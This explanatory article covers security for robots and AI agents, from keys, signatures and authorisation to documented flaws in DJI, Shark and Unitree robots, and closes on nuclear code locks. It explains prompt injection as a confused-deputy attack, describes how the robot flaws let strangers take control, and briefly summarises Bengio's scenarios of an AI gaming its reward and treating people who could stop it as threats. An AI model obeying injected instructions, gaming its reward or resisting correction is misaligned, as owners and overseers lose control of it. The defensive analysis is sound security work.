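# Keeping autonomous devices under their owner's control: authentication, tamper resistance and audit logs

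## What it takes to keep a device under its owner's control

An autonomous device, such as a robot vacuum, delivery drone or humanoid home robot, carries out tasks without a person steering each movement. A software agent is the computer equivalent, a program built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans its own steps and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a robot's motors. Owners expect these devices and agents to work for them, but most are connected to a network, where other people can send them messages, and some devices move through places where a stranger can pick them up.

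Engineers rely on five main safeguards to keep the wrong people from giving a device orders. Authentication checks who is giving a command. Authorisation checks whether that party may give this command to this device. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Tamper resistance makes it hard for a person holding the device to alter it or read its secrets. Audit logging keeps a record of commands, decisions and actions that someone else can check later. All five are older than language models and were developed for ordinary programs, which follow fixed code. It is less clear how well they work for a machine that decides its own next step.

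### Obeying the wrong person, and overstepping

The owner is the person or organisation that deploys the device, sets its permissions and can revoke them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers tried to break live software agents, uses nearly the same definition. A third party, which the paper calls a "non-owner", is anyone who deals with the device but lacks the owner's authority over it. The paper also names a provider, the company that supplies the underlying language model. The provider is an awkward case because it isn't the owner but shapes the agent's behaviour through training before the owner switches it on.

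A third party hijacks a device by getting it to follow their instructions instead of the owner's. Rogue behaviour is any action the device takes against the owner's instructions or outside its permissions, whether or not a hijacker caused it.

Suppose a home robot can open the front door, and its owner has told it to keep the door shut after ten at night. If a burglar steals the owner's password and uses it to make the robot open the door at eleven, the burglar has hijacked the robot. Now suppose that the owner asked the robot that afternoon to bring in a parcel when it comes, and the robot opens the door to the courier at eleven. The robot breaks the same rule in both cases, but only the first is a hijacking.

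Security bodies have begun to list these two failures separately. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* puts "Agent Goal Hijack" first and "Rogue Agents" tenth, and reserves the word "rogue" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. A month later, the US standards institute NIST asked the public for advice on agent security. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that read hostile data from agents that do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". It places between them models that someone corrupted by poisoning their training data. A poisoned model may misbehave years later, when no attacker is present, so whether to call that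 hijacking is partly a matter of judgment.

### Keys, signatures and fresh numbers

Four of the five safeguards rely on cryptography, and even logs need it to prevent anyone from secretly rewriting them. A few cryptographic tools meet most of these needs.

The simplest method uses a secret key, a long random number that the phone and the robot both hold. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try one by one. The phone scrambles each message with the key, and only the same key can unscramble it. The phone can also use the key to compute a short tag from each message and send the tag along with it. The robot recomputes the tag, and if the tags match, the message came from a holder of the key and nobody changed it on the way.

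With a secret-key system, both sides hold the same key, so an authentication tag can't show an outsider which of them made it. And if a manufacturer ships one secret key in every unit of a model, anyone who takes one unit apart and extracts the key has the key to all of them.

Public-key cryptography avoids this with a pair of keys that a device generates together. The private key stays where it was made. The public key can go to anyone, because computing the private key from it would take an impractical amount of time. A stranger can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key will open. The pair also makes digital signatures possible:

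- signature = Sign(private key, message)
- Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

Anyone with the public key can run the second line, but only the private key can produce a signature that passes. Changing one letter of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature does not show that the owner was holding the phone, or that the public key belongs to the owner. The robot needs a separate record of whose key it is, usually made when the owner first pairs the robot with the phone.

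A hash function turns any input, from one word to a whole operating system, into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same input always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A robot's maker can therefore sign the hash of a software update instead of the whole file. The robot hashes the file it receives and checks that the result matches the signed hash.

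A token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service as proof of identity or permission. After the owner logs in, the maker's server might give the owner's phone a signed token that names the user, lists what that user may do and includes an expiry time. The owner then doesn't have to type a password for every command. Many tokens can be used by whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one has the owner's access until it expires. The signature shows only that the server issued the token, so the service that receives it still has to check which user and which device it covers.

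None of this yet stops a replay. An attacker records the owner's signed "unlock" message on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. The signature is still valid, and encryption is no help, because the attacker can resend a message without being able to read it. The usual cure is a fresh random number, or nonce. Before it accepts a command the robot sends the phone a new number *r*, and the phone returns

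Sign(private key, "unlock the front door" + robot's serial number + *r*).

The robot accepts each random value *r* only once, so a command recorded on Monday fails when replayed on Tuesday because it contains Monday's *r*. This requires an extra exchange of messages before each command and a robot with a decent source of randomness. Where the exchange is impractical, designers use counters, which depend on the device's memory, or timestamps, which depend on its clock.

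### One command, from the phone to the door

A home robot's owner is at work and taps "unlock the front door" in an app because a plumber is waiting outside. The message travels over the mobile network to a server run by the robot's maker, then over the home Wi-Fi to the robot. The robot then sends a short message to an electronic lock.

Anyone who operates part of the network between the owner's phone and the robot can copy the messages that pass through it. Encryption makes those copies unreadable. Without it, an eavesdropper can learn that the owner is out and the door is about to open. Worse, the eavesdropper may also capture the token sent with the command, which can be used again. If the phone encrypts messages to the maker's server and the server re-encrypts them for the robot, the server and anyone who breaks into it can read them all. Encryption also doesn't identify the sender,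 because a stranger can encrypt a message to the robot's public key as easily as the owner can.

Authentication identifies the sender. The robot verifies the signature against the public key it stored at pairing and confirms that the random number is the one it just issued. If it skips these checks, anyone who can send it a message can open the door. Common but weak substitutes include trusting any device on the same Wi-Fi and relying on the name at the top of a message. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority, and display names on a chat service are easy to change. Pairing is also a weak point, because a robot that accepts the first phone that tries to pair will accept a thief's phone as readily as the owner's. If the robot obeys spoken orders, someone can also bypass the signature check by shouting through the letterbox.

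After verifying a command's signature, a device must still check whether the sender is allowed to give that command. This check is called authorisation. The cleaner's phone, for example, may be on the robot's list of known keys with permission to start the vacuuming but not to unlock doors. Without authorisation, every recognised user has the powers of the owner. If a maker's server has a million customers and checks only that the sender is a customer, not that the robot is theirs, a million people could control the robot. The usual rule, least privilege, is to give each person or program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's request in the Federal Register (2026) lists this rule among the measures that organisations have begun to apply to agents. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place the permission check between an agent's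 plan and the tools that carry it out. They add that an agent whose reasoning an attacker has already corrupted may get past that check, which is a reason to put a second check in the lock.

An attacker who has the robot in hand, rather than reaching it over the network, can tamper with the list of trusted keys in its memory. A house guest or previous owner with a cable and ten minutes could add a key, and the robot would then accept the intruder as a trusted user. Tamper resistance is meant to make this slow and expensive. A typical design keeps private keys in a chip that signs messages but never releases the keys, and starts only software whose hash the maker has signed. Tamper evidence is a more modest aim, which is to let the owner detect an alteration afterwards, as with a broken seal. Attestation goes further by having trusted hardware sign a statement of which software the robot is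 running, and the lock can require that statement before it carries out the robot's commands.

All of these measures assume that the manufacturer is honest. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann hosted by Google Research, points out that a proof of a chip design's security only helps if the chip in the device matches that design. Tamper resistance that hinders a thief also hinders an owner who wants to repair the robot.

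Finally, the robot and the lock each record the time, the command, the key that signed it and what they did. Logging doesn't stop an attack as it happens, but a missing log helps the attacker, because an owner who comes home to an open door can't tell whether a burglar, a plumber or a fault was responsible, and doesn't know which key to revoke. An attacker who controls the robot can alter any log the robot can edit, so at least one copy should be kept elsewhere. That copy also needs protection, because it shows when the house is empty.

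In the case of the late parcel, the request came from the owner's phone with a valid signature, nobody intercepted it, and the robot's software is exactly what the maker shipped. Encryption, authentication and tamper resistance don't help, because none of the problems they guard against has occurred. Authorisation can still stop the robot if the lock enforces the ten o'clock rule, and the owner can at least learn what happened from the log. How useful each of the five safeguards is therefore depends heavily on whether there is a hijacker. Peterson and colleagues see limits on an agent's actions as one of six ways to hold it to its principal's wishes, along with choosing the agent, inspecting its internals, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. They argue that limits alone miss some harmful actions, for instance where the agent benefits from misbehaving.

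### The confused deputy

An attacker can hijack a device even when every check above passes. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he calls nearly true, set at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

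Hardy explains the problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse all files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to that directory, and the programmers wrote that part of the code before anyone had thought of the name SYSX. A ban on the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. Tymshare added a command with which a program could specify whose authority it was using, its own or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

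He says the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The compiler is a deputy, a program that acts with authority others have given it, and the customer confused it about whose authority to use. His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no rights over BILL would have no capability for that file to give, so the attack couldn't start.

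A home robot can be misused in the same way as the compiler. Suppose a courier at the door says that the parcel has to go inside, and the robot asks the lock to open. The lock authenticates the robot, checks that it is allowed to open the door, and opens. The robot had real authority from the owner but used it for the courier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that language models are especially prone to this. Its *prompt injection is not sql injection* describes them as an "inherently confusable deputy" because they don't separate instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits that weakness when an agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page it reads.

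Capabilities would limit the damage here too, but they probably wouldn't end it as cleanly as they did for the compiler. Hardy requires the program to state which capability it is using for which purpose. A compiler's programmer can make that choice once, in the code, but in an agent that holds several capabilities, the language model may make it each time, after reading whatever the courier has said. Adoption is another obstacle. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Peterson and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a secure mechanism has little chance of wide use if it costs even 3% more than an insecure one.

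### Is a hijacker the likelier cause?

A common claim about AI is that when a machine acts against its owner, the cause is more likely to be a person hijacking or otherwise misusing it than something that arose in the machine itself. If that is right, keeping agents under control is mostly ordinary security work, and the five safeguards cover most of the problem.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the person most closely associated with a version of this claim. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy (2016) calls the science-fiction story of machines that become self-aware and rebel "perhaps the least likely type of this problem". He considers deliberate acts by unethical people, engineering mistakes and effects of the system's surroundings much more likely, but he does not rank hijackers above faulty design. A robot that opens the door at eleven because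 its designers never made it weigh a standing rule against a new request is an example of an engineering mistake.

The article relies on Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous by cause and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. Hijacking comes under "on purpose, post-deployment". His examples include hackers who flip a single sign in a system's goal, so that a program meant to minimise cancer cases maximises them, and people who feed a system false information. He classes misread commands and misaligned goals as mistakes. He considers a third cause, malevolent design, the most important problem because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault on purpose. That is a good reason to fear such a designer, but the argument concerns how bad the result would be and how hard it would be to defend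 against, and includes no estimate of how often it will happen.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) fits the hijacking claim even less well than its subject suggests. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that systems built to do harm could be a much more serious problem than unintended failures, but they list software poorly protected against hackers alongside bugs and design mistakes, on the less serious side of the comparison.

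The paper by Peterson and colleagues also comes close to supporting the claim about hijackers, but doesn't quite do so. It says that society should worry less about accidents than about "deliberate abuse", but it is discussing advanced nanotechnology. It calls sophisticated attackers the primary threat, but in a passage on biological and cyber attacks. When it discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, the attacker is often the AI itself, finding and exploiting holes in badly secured computers. Peterson and colleagues want secure computing as a foundation for AI safety whoever the attacker is, and someone who rejected the claim about hijackers could agree with nearly all of the paper.

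In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, uses "rogue" for an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, a much narrower and worse category than disobedient household robots. He thinks the fastest route to such a system is for someone to build it on purpose, and that a few genocidal people would be enough once the method is public. He also describes unintended routes. An AI may adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal, as when a system told to fix the climate concludes that people are the obstacle. It may find a way to cheat on the reward it was trained to seek, and then treat anyone who might stop the cheating as a threat. Competition between companies and between armies may favor increasingly autonomous systems without anyone having chosen that outcome. Bengio calls the unintended routes broader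 and less well understood, but he doesn't say whether they are more probable than the deliberate one.

His genocidal builder owns the machine. It does what its owner tells it, so it hasn't gone rogue in the sense used for the home robot, and authentication would only confirm that the order was genuine. "Human misuse" therefore lumps together owners with bad intentions, designers with bad intentions, and third parties who take over someone else's device. The five safeguards are mainly meant to stop those third parties, so evidence that people are the chief danger in AI would not show that hijackers are the chief danger to owners.

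Measuring how often an agent acts against its owner because a third party interfered with it requires incidents sorted by cause. None of these sources gives such a count, and most predate language-model agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list hijacking first and rogue agents tenth, but their announcement gives no incident counts for either. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 allow at least a rough comparison, since some agents obeyed strangers and others overstepped with no stranger involved.

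## Robots that accepted a stranger as their owner: the DJI Romo and Unitree machines

The easiest hijackings to understand are those in which a device works as built, but its maker left out a check. DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, made that mistake with its first robot vacuum, the Romo. The Romo has a camera and a microphone and costs around $2,000, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Most of what the public knows about the flaw comes from a February 2026 report by The Verge, a technology news site. The report appears in full as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

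### One token, about 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona and leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company, isn't a security professional. He wanted to steer his Romo with a PlayStation controller, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicates with DJI's servers, and built his own remote-control app. To prove that he owned a Romo, the app sent the servers a token he had extracted from his machine. The token was valid for his own vacuum, but the servers also accepted it for everyone else's.

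Azdoufal repeated this live for a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Every three seconds, the vacuums sent their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning, how far they had travelled and which obstacles they had met. Press reports usually round the number of vacuums to 7,000. Including DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, he had access to more than 10,000 devices.

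Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, writes that a few keystrokes opened live cameras and microphones in strangers' homes. Azdoufal told The Verge that he had been able to drive other vacuums and watch and listen through them, and that he had tried it with a friend. But DJI had fixed that part of the vulnerability by the day of the demonstration. The reporter gave him the 14-digit serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. From another country, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. The only video he opened in the demonstration was from his own Romo, which he viewed without entering its security PIN. DJI has since conceded a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised people to see live video, so the claim about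 cameras is credible, but the reporter saw only maps and status messages from other people's homes.

### What the broker should have refused

The Romo exchanges messages with DJI's servers through MQTT, a standard protocol for small connected devices. Every message passes through a central server called the broker (DroneXL, 2026). The sender labels each message with a topic, and the broker delivers it to every program that has subscribed to that topic.

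Suppose, with invented names, that vacuum 1234 publishes its battery level under "vacuums/1234/status" and listens for orders under "vacuums/1234/commands". The owner's phone does the reverse. MQTT also lets a program subscribe with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any topic, which is handy for an engineer who wants to watch a whole fleet. It also means that the broker needs an access control list, a table of who may read or write each topic. For the owner of vacuum 1234 the table would be short:

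- read vacuums/1234/status
- write vacuums/1234/commands
- refuse everything else

DJI's broker had no list of which devices each user could access, according to DroneXL, so anyone who logged in with a valid token could subscribe to every device's messages. Reading messages lets a stranger collect floor plans and writing them lets a stranger drive the vacuum, so each needs its own rule. DroneXL explains only the reading, but if Azdoufal could also steer other people's machines, as he says, DJI must have failed to restrict writing too.

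The servers correctly authenticated the user as a DJI customer, but they skipped authorisation, the check on whether that customer was allowed to use that vacuum. DJI called the fault "a backend permission validation issue".

The company also stressed that the Romo had always encrypted its traffic with TLS, which secure websites also use. DroneXL calls this true but irrelevant. TLS protects the connection between a vacuum and the broker, and separately the connection between the broker and an app. The broker decrypts each message when it arrives and encrypts it again for each subscriber. Azdoufal was a subscriber, so the broker sent him strangers' floor plans over an encrypted connection. TLS, he told The Verge, "only protects the pipe, not what's inside the pipe". DJI also said that it stored Romo data on servers in the United States, but Azdoufal had just read data from several regions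 while in Spain. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, answered that a server's location does not stop DJI's employees in China from reading the data.

### Two patches and a disputed statement

DJI says that its own staff found the flaw during a routine review in late January, and that it issued patches on 8 and 10 February. Both patches changed DJI's servers, so owners had nothing to install.

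On Tuesday 10 February, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue "last week". About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him data. DJI then explained that it hadn't applied the first patch to all its "service nodes", the machines that share the work of a large online service. The second patch covered the rest, and by Wednesday morning Azdoufal's app could no longer reach any robot, including his own.

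The first statement was wrong, but it may have been an honest mistake, because a test that reached a repaired server would not have shown that others were still unrepaired. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself in January. DJI's public account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, says its own staff found the flaw before two independent researchers reported it. People outside the company cannot tell from the published record who is right.

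Two other problems remained after the February patches. One was the PIN bypass, which DJI fixed by late February, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). The Verge's reporter considered the other too serious to describe until DJI had more time to fix it. DJI paid $30,000 for a single discovery to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the email about the payment. DJI's public account lists security certifications that the Romo already held, including one to a European standard for connected consumer products. If the Romo had them before February, the assessors had missed a fault that an amateur found by accident. DJI made privacy a selling point when it launched the Romo 2 in September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

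*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes how a researcher who uses the name tokay0 found nearly the same fault as DJI's in robot vacuums from Shark, an American brand. Shark had given every vacuum its own digital certificate, a signed file that identifies the device to the server. That is good practice, but the permissions attached to each certificate were far too broad. With the certificate from one vacuum he had bought, tokay0 could command another he had bought and, on models with the hardware, access its camera, stored map and Wi-Fi password. In a day of monitoring one region of the cloud service, he recorded the serial numbers of over 1.5 million Shark devices, of which roughly 674,000 sent the kind of reply linked to the command feature. He didn't take over those machines. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions on its servers by 20 July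 2026.

### One key for every Unitree robot

Unitree, a Chinese company that makes comparatively cheap walking robots, had a more basic problem because its robots could barely distinguish an owner from a passer-by. Andreas Makris and Finisterre, the researcher who criticised DJI's servers, published the flaw as UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of.

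The flaw was in the setup process, in which the owner's phone sends the home's Wi-Fi password to the new robot over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Unitree encrypted these setup messages, but every robot used the same built-in keys, and Makris had published them in July. To confirm that the sender was an authorised user, the robot decrypted the message and checked that it contained a fixed word, which was the same for every robot. The robot therefore accepted anyone who had the keys and knew the word as its owner.

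An intruder who got that far could supply a Wi-Fi name and password, which the setup program inserted into a command that it ran as root, with full privileges over the computer. NVD (2025), the US government's catalogue of software flaws, records that a malicious entry in the Wi-Fi settings could make the robot run the intruder's commands. Treating the name and password as plain text would have limited the damage. Much like Hardy's compiler, the setup program was a deputy that used its own authority on text a stranger had supplied.

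A hijacked Unitree robot has a Bluetooth radio and the same keys as every other unit, so it can search for more Unitree robots within range and take them over too, with nobody present. Security researchers call such an attack "wormable". Giving each robot its own keys would add some work at the factory, but a hijacked robot's keys would then not work on other robots.

Makris and Finisterre had first written to Unitree in May. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped replying in July, and the two researchers then decided to publish. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris was worried about Nottinghamshire Police in Britain, who were testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored his warning.

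Makris had an earlier reason to distrust Unitree. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that he and another researcher had found an apparent backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, on the older Go1 robot dog. Makris said he couldn't tell whether Unitree introduced such faults deliberately or through sloppy work, and thought both equally bad. The distinction does matter to owners in one respect, because a careless maker can repair a missing check, while a maker that wants access to its customers' robots can add a new way in with the next update.

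Owners could do little about this themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised them to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but said they would need to hack a robot "to secure it for real."

### The G1 a year later

Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in Unitree's robots. The abstract of a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025 describes a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let the speakers take over any G1 connected to the internet. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalogue, recorded that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's software updates, though nobody had published a way to deliver an altered update to a robot.

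On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a more detailed study of the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. He found two ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speakers. He reproduced both on four robots with software versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian computer-security magazine Xakep.

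The first route started from the robot's local network. One service on the robot passed on control messages without verifying who had sent them, and another saved uploaded files without checking the destination. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) adds that a fixed encryption key was stored in a file that any program on the robot could read.

The second route used Bluetooth, where Unitree had improved on its 2025 design by requiring the phone to have a secret key to get past the first exchange. A robot would send an encrypted copy of that key to any nearby device that requested it, but only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. However, as Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, accounts were free, and the service decrypted the key for any logged-in Unitree account without checking whether it belonged to the robot's owner. Laflamme could therefore get the decrypted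 key from Unitree's server without breaking the encryption.

With the key, he could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join a network he controlled. He then used further programming faults to gain full control. A hijacked G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range, although he tested this on only two robots in one room. He warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

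Unitree had closed the worst gap before Laflamme published. In July it changed its cloud service to release a robot's key only to an account bound to that robot, so a stranger with a free account could no longer get it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that the robot still accepted a first Bluetooth message from a device it had never paired with, and that a memory fault in its Bluetooth software remained. Owners could still recover the key to their own robots. The Hacker News could not verify any software release that fixed either route.

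Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but as of December he hadn't checked it himself. Unitree had also become more responsive. Laflamme described working with its security team as close to ideal, and the company paid him bounties, which Paganini puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I. at $6,700.

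The July fix also left a smaller problem. Xakep points out that an attacker who already has a robot's key can still use it, because the cloud check only controls who receives a key after the fix. If the key stays the same when a robot is sold or given away, a previous owner who kept a copy could regain access.

### Demonstrations, and one known abuse

The Romo, Shark and Unitree findings all come from people testing machines, mostly their own. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". It later said publicly that it had found no evidence of misuse of customer data. Both statements rest on DJI's own investigation, and no one has publicly explained the exceptions. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence of criminals using the Shark flaw. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability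 database, lists the exploitation status of the 2025 Unitree flaw as proof of concept, which means that working attack code existed but not that anyone had used it on a victim.

The security company Rescana claimed "active exploitation" in a heading of its alert about the G1 flaws. The alert's list of "indicators of compromise", which should contain traces left by attackers, includes Laflamme's write-up and a news article about it. Neither is evidence that attackers have used the flaws.

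However, criminals or pranksters have hijacked robot vacuums. The Verge recalled in its Romo report that in 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums and used them to chase pets and yell racist slurs. Those owners knew something was wrong, but someone who quietly watches a camera feed gives the owner no such sign, and often only the manufacturer's server records could reveal it. The small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that few people have been victims.

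In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database that shows how common such weaknesses are. According to its first results, reported in Modern Robotics & A.I., 167 of 255 published weaknesses specific to robots could be attacked over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database counts weaknesses, and researchers look hardest at robots they can afford to buy, so its figures are a poor guide to how often anyone has exploited one.

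These flaws matter for the claim that hijackers are the main reason machines act against their owners. The Romo flaw exposed about 7,000 vacuums to a single customer, and the Shark flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands. Those are counts of machines a hijacker could have reached, and the number of recorded hijackings is tiny by comparison. None of the flaws depended on the robot making a bad decision, so a vacuum that cannot plan is just as easy to hijack if its maker's server doesn't check who owns it.

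### From the factory to the second owner

The remedies are well known and none of them is specific to robots. They are easiest to follow through the life of one machine.

At the factory, each robot should generate its own key pair and keep the private key. The maker signs a certificate that links the public key to the robot's serial number. Some cheap devices can't handle public-key cryptography comfortably, and their makers can derive a separate secret key for each one instead:

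device key = HMAC(master key, serial number)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key as input. Someone who takes apart one robot learns that robot's key but can't work backwards from it to the master key. The maker must guard the master key, because anyone who steals it can compute every robot's key. With key pairs, the maker never needs the robots' private keys. In either design, the serial number only identifies the robot. It is often printed on the box, so knowing it should never be enough to get a floor plan.

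The next step is pairing, which sets whose phone can control the robot. The robot should accept a new phone only in the minute or two after someone presses a button on its body. Being within Bluetooth range isn't enough, because radio passes through walls and a neighbour's phone may be in range. The owner can also type in a code from the robot's screen or from a label under its lid. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so the pairing method must prevent an attacker from recording the exchange and trying them all later on a computer. If every guess has to go through the robot, and the robot allows only five, a stranger's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 200,000.

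During pairing, the robot stores the phone's public key as the owner's, and the phone stores the robot's. The program that receives the Wi-Fi password should have permission to change only the Wi-Fi settings, and it should never run any part of what it receives as a command. After the first phone is paired, adding another should require an existing owner's approval as well as the button, because otherwise any visitor left alone with the robot for a minute could become its owner.

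Whenever the phone connects again, the two devices should challenge each other with fresh random numbers, *p* from the phone and *r* from the robot:

1. The phone sends *p*.
2. The robot sends *r* and Sign(robot's private key, "robot" + serial number + *p* + *r*).
3. The phone sends Sign(phone's private key, "phone" + serial number + *p* + *r*).

Each side checks the other's signature against the public key it stored at pairing. The robot's signature protects the owner from a fake robot set up to collect the Wi-Fi password. The words "robot" and "phone" in the signed text prevent an attacker from returning one side's answer as if it came from the other. In practice the signed text also includes the data both sides use to compute a temporary key, so that nobody between them can substitute a different key. The phone then uses the temporary key to tag each command, and adds a counter so that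 the robot can reject repeats.

These signatures would have stopped the stranger with Unitree's shared key. They would not have stopped Azdoufal, whose credentials were real. For that, the server has to ask about ownership every time:

allow(user, robot, action) = the user is currently bound to this robot, and the user's role permits this action

The check also has to cover requests for data and keys, since the G1's cloud service mishandled a request for a key. Ordinary servers can run the check on every message, because 7,000 vacuums that report every three seconds produce only about 2,300 messages a second. Testing the check also takes little work, since an engineer only has to log in as one customer, request access to another customer's robot and confirm that every server node refuses.

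Large services make mistakes, so the robot should also verify the owner's signature itself. It will then ignore a stranger's command that the broker delivers by accident. This check doesn't protect privacy, because a stranger can read the robot's messages without sending it a command. To protect video and maps, the robot can encrypt them so that only the owner's phone can decrypt them. This also prevents the broker and the maker's employees from seeing them, but the maker can't analyse the video on its servers or recover it for an owner who loses the phone.

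Owners also need to be able to see who is connected and remove them. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in the controller app for the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. One let an intruder join a live session without the real operator noticing. Another let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from taking back control. INCIBE reported no fix for either flaw.

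When the owner sells the robot, the server should delete the seller's binding, and the robot should erase its record of paired phones, its map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. It should also replace any secret key that the seller could have copied. Old tokens need to stop working at the same moment. One method is to give each robot an ownership number that increases by one with every transfer, and to write the current number into each token. The robot and the server then reject any token with an outdated number. A robot that is switched off can't receive the new number, so tokens should also expire quickly, and the buyer's first pairing should trigger the same reset.

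Makers still have to decide what happens when the seller forgets to release the robot. If holding down a button clears the old owner, a thief can do it too. If only the old owner can release it, an honest buyer may be stuck with a $20,000 humanoid they can't use. Makers usually compromise by letting the buyer send proof of purchase to customer support, but a thief with a convincing forged receipt may be able to get the robot released as well.

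## Locks against whoever holds the device: permissive action links and modern secure hardware

A thief who has a robot can open its case without going through customer support, and checks on the maker's server don't protect what is stored inside. The US government faced a far more dangerous version of this problem around 1960, when it kept nuclear weapons on allied airfields. It responded with the permissive action link, a code lock meant to work even against people standing next to the weapon.

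### Nuclear weapons on allied runways

American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found aircraft on the runway carrying fully operational nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Anderson (2020) quotes an account in which the sentry in Germany was asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, and said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

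On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, whether American or allied troops held it. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), now declassified, contains his order and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stop a single deranged person
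- meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- keep a weapon unusable after an organised group or a foreign power seizes it

He thought existing measures already dealt with part of the danger from a deranged individual. He wrote that no lock could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

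Anderson presents Kennedy's order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later. He also writes that Congress heard mainly about the danger from foreigners, while Wiesner's list put a mad American officer first. The list did put the officer first, but Wiesner ranked his aims by technical difficulty, so the ranking doesn't show which danger worried him most. In any case, the designers had to plan for misuse by the weapon's own guards as well as by thieves.

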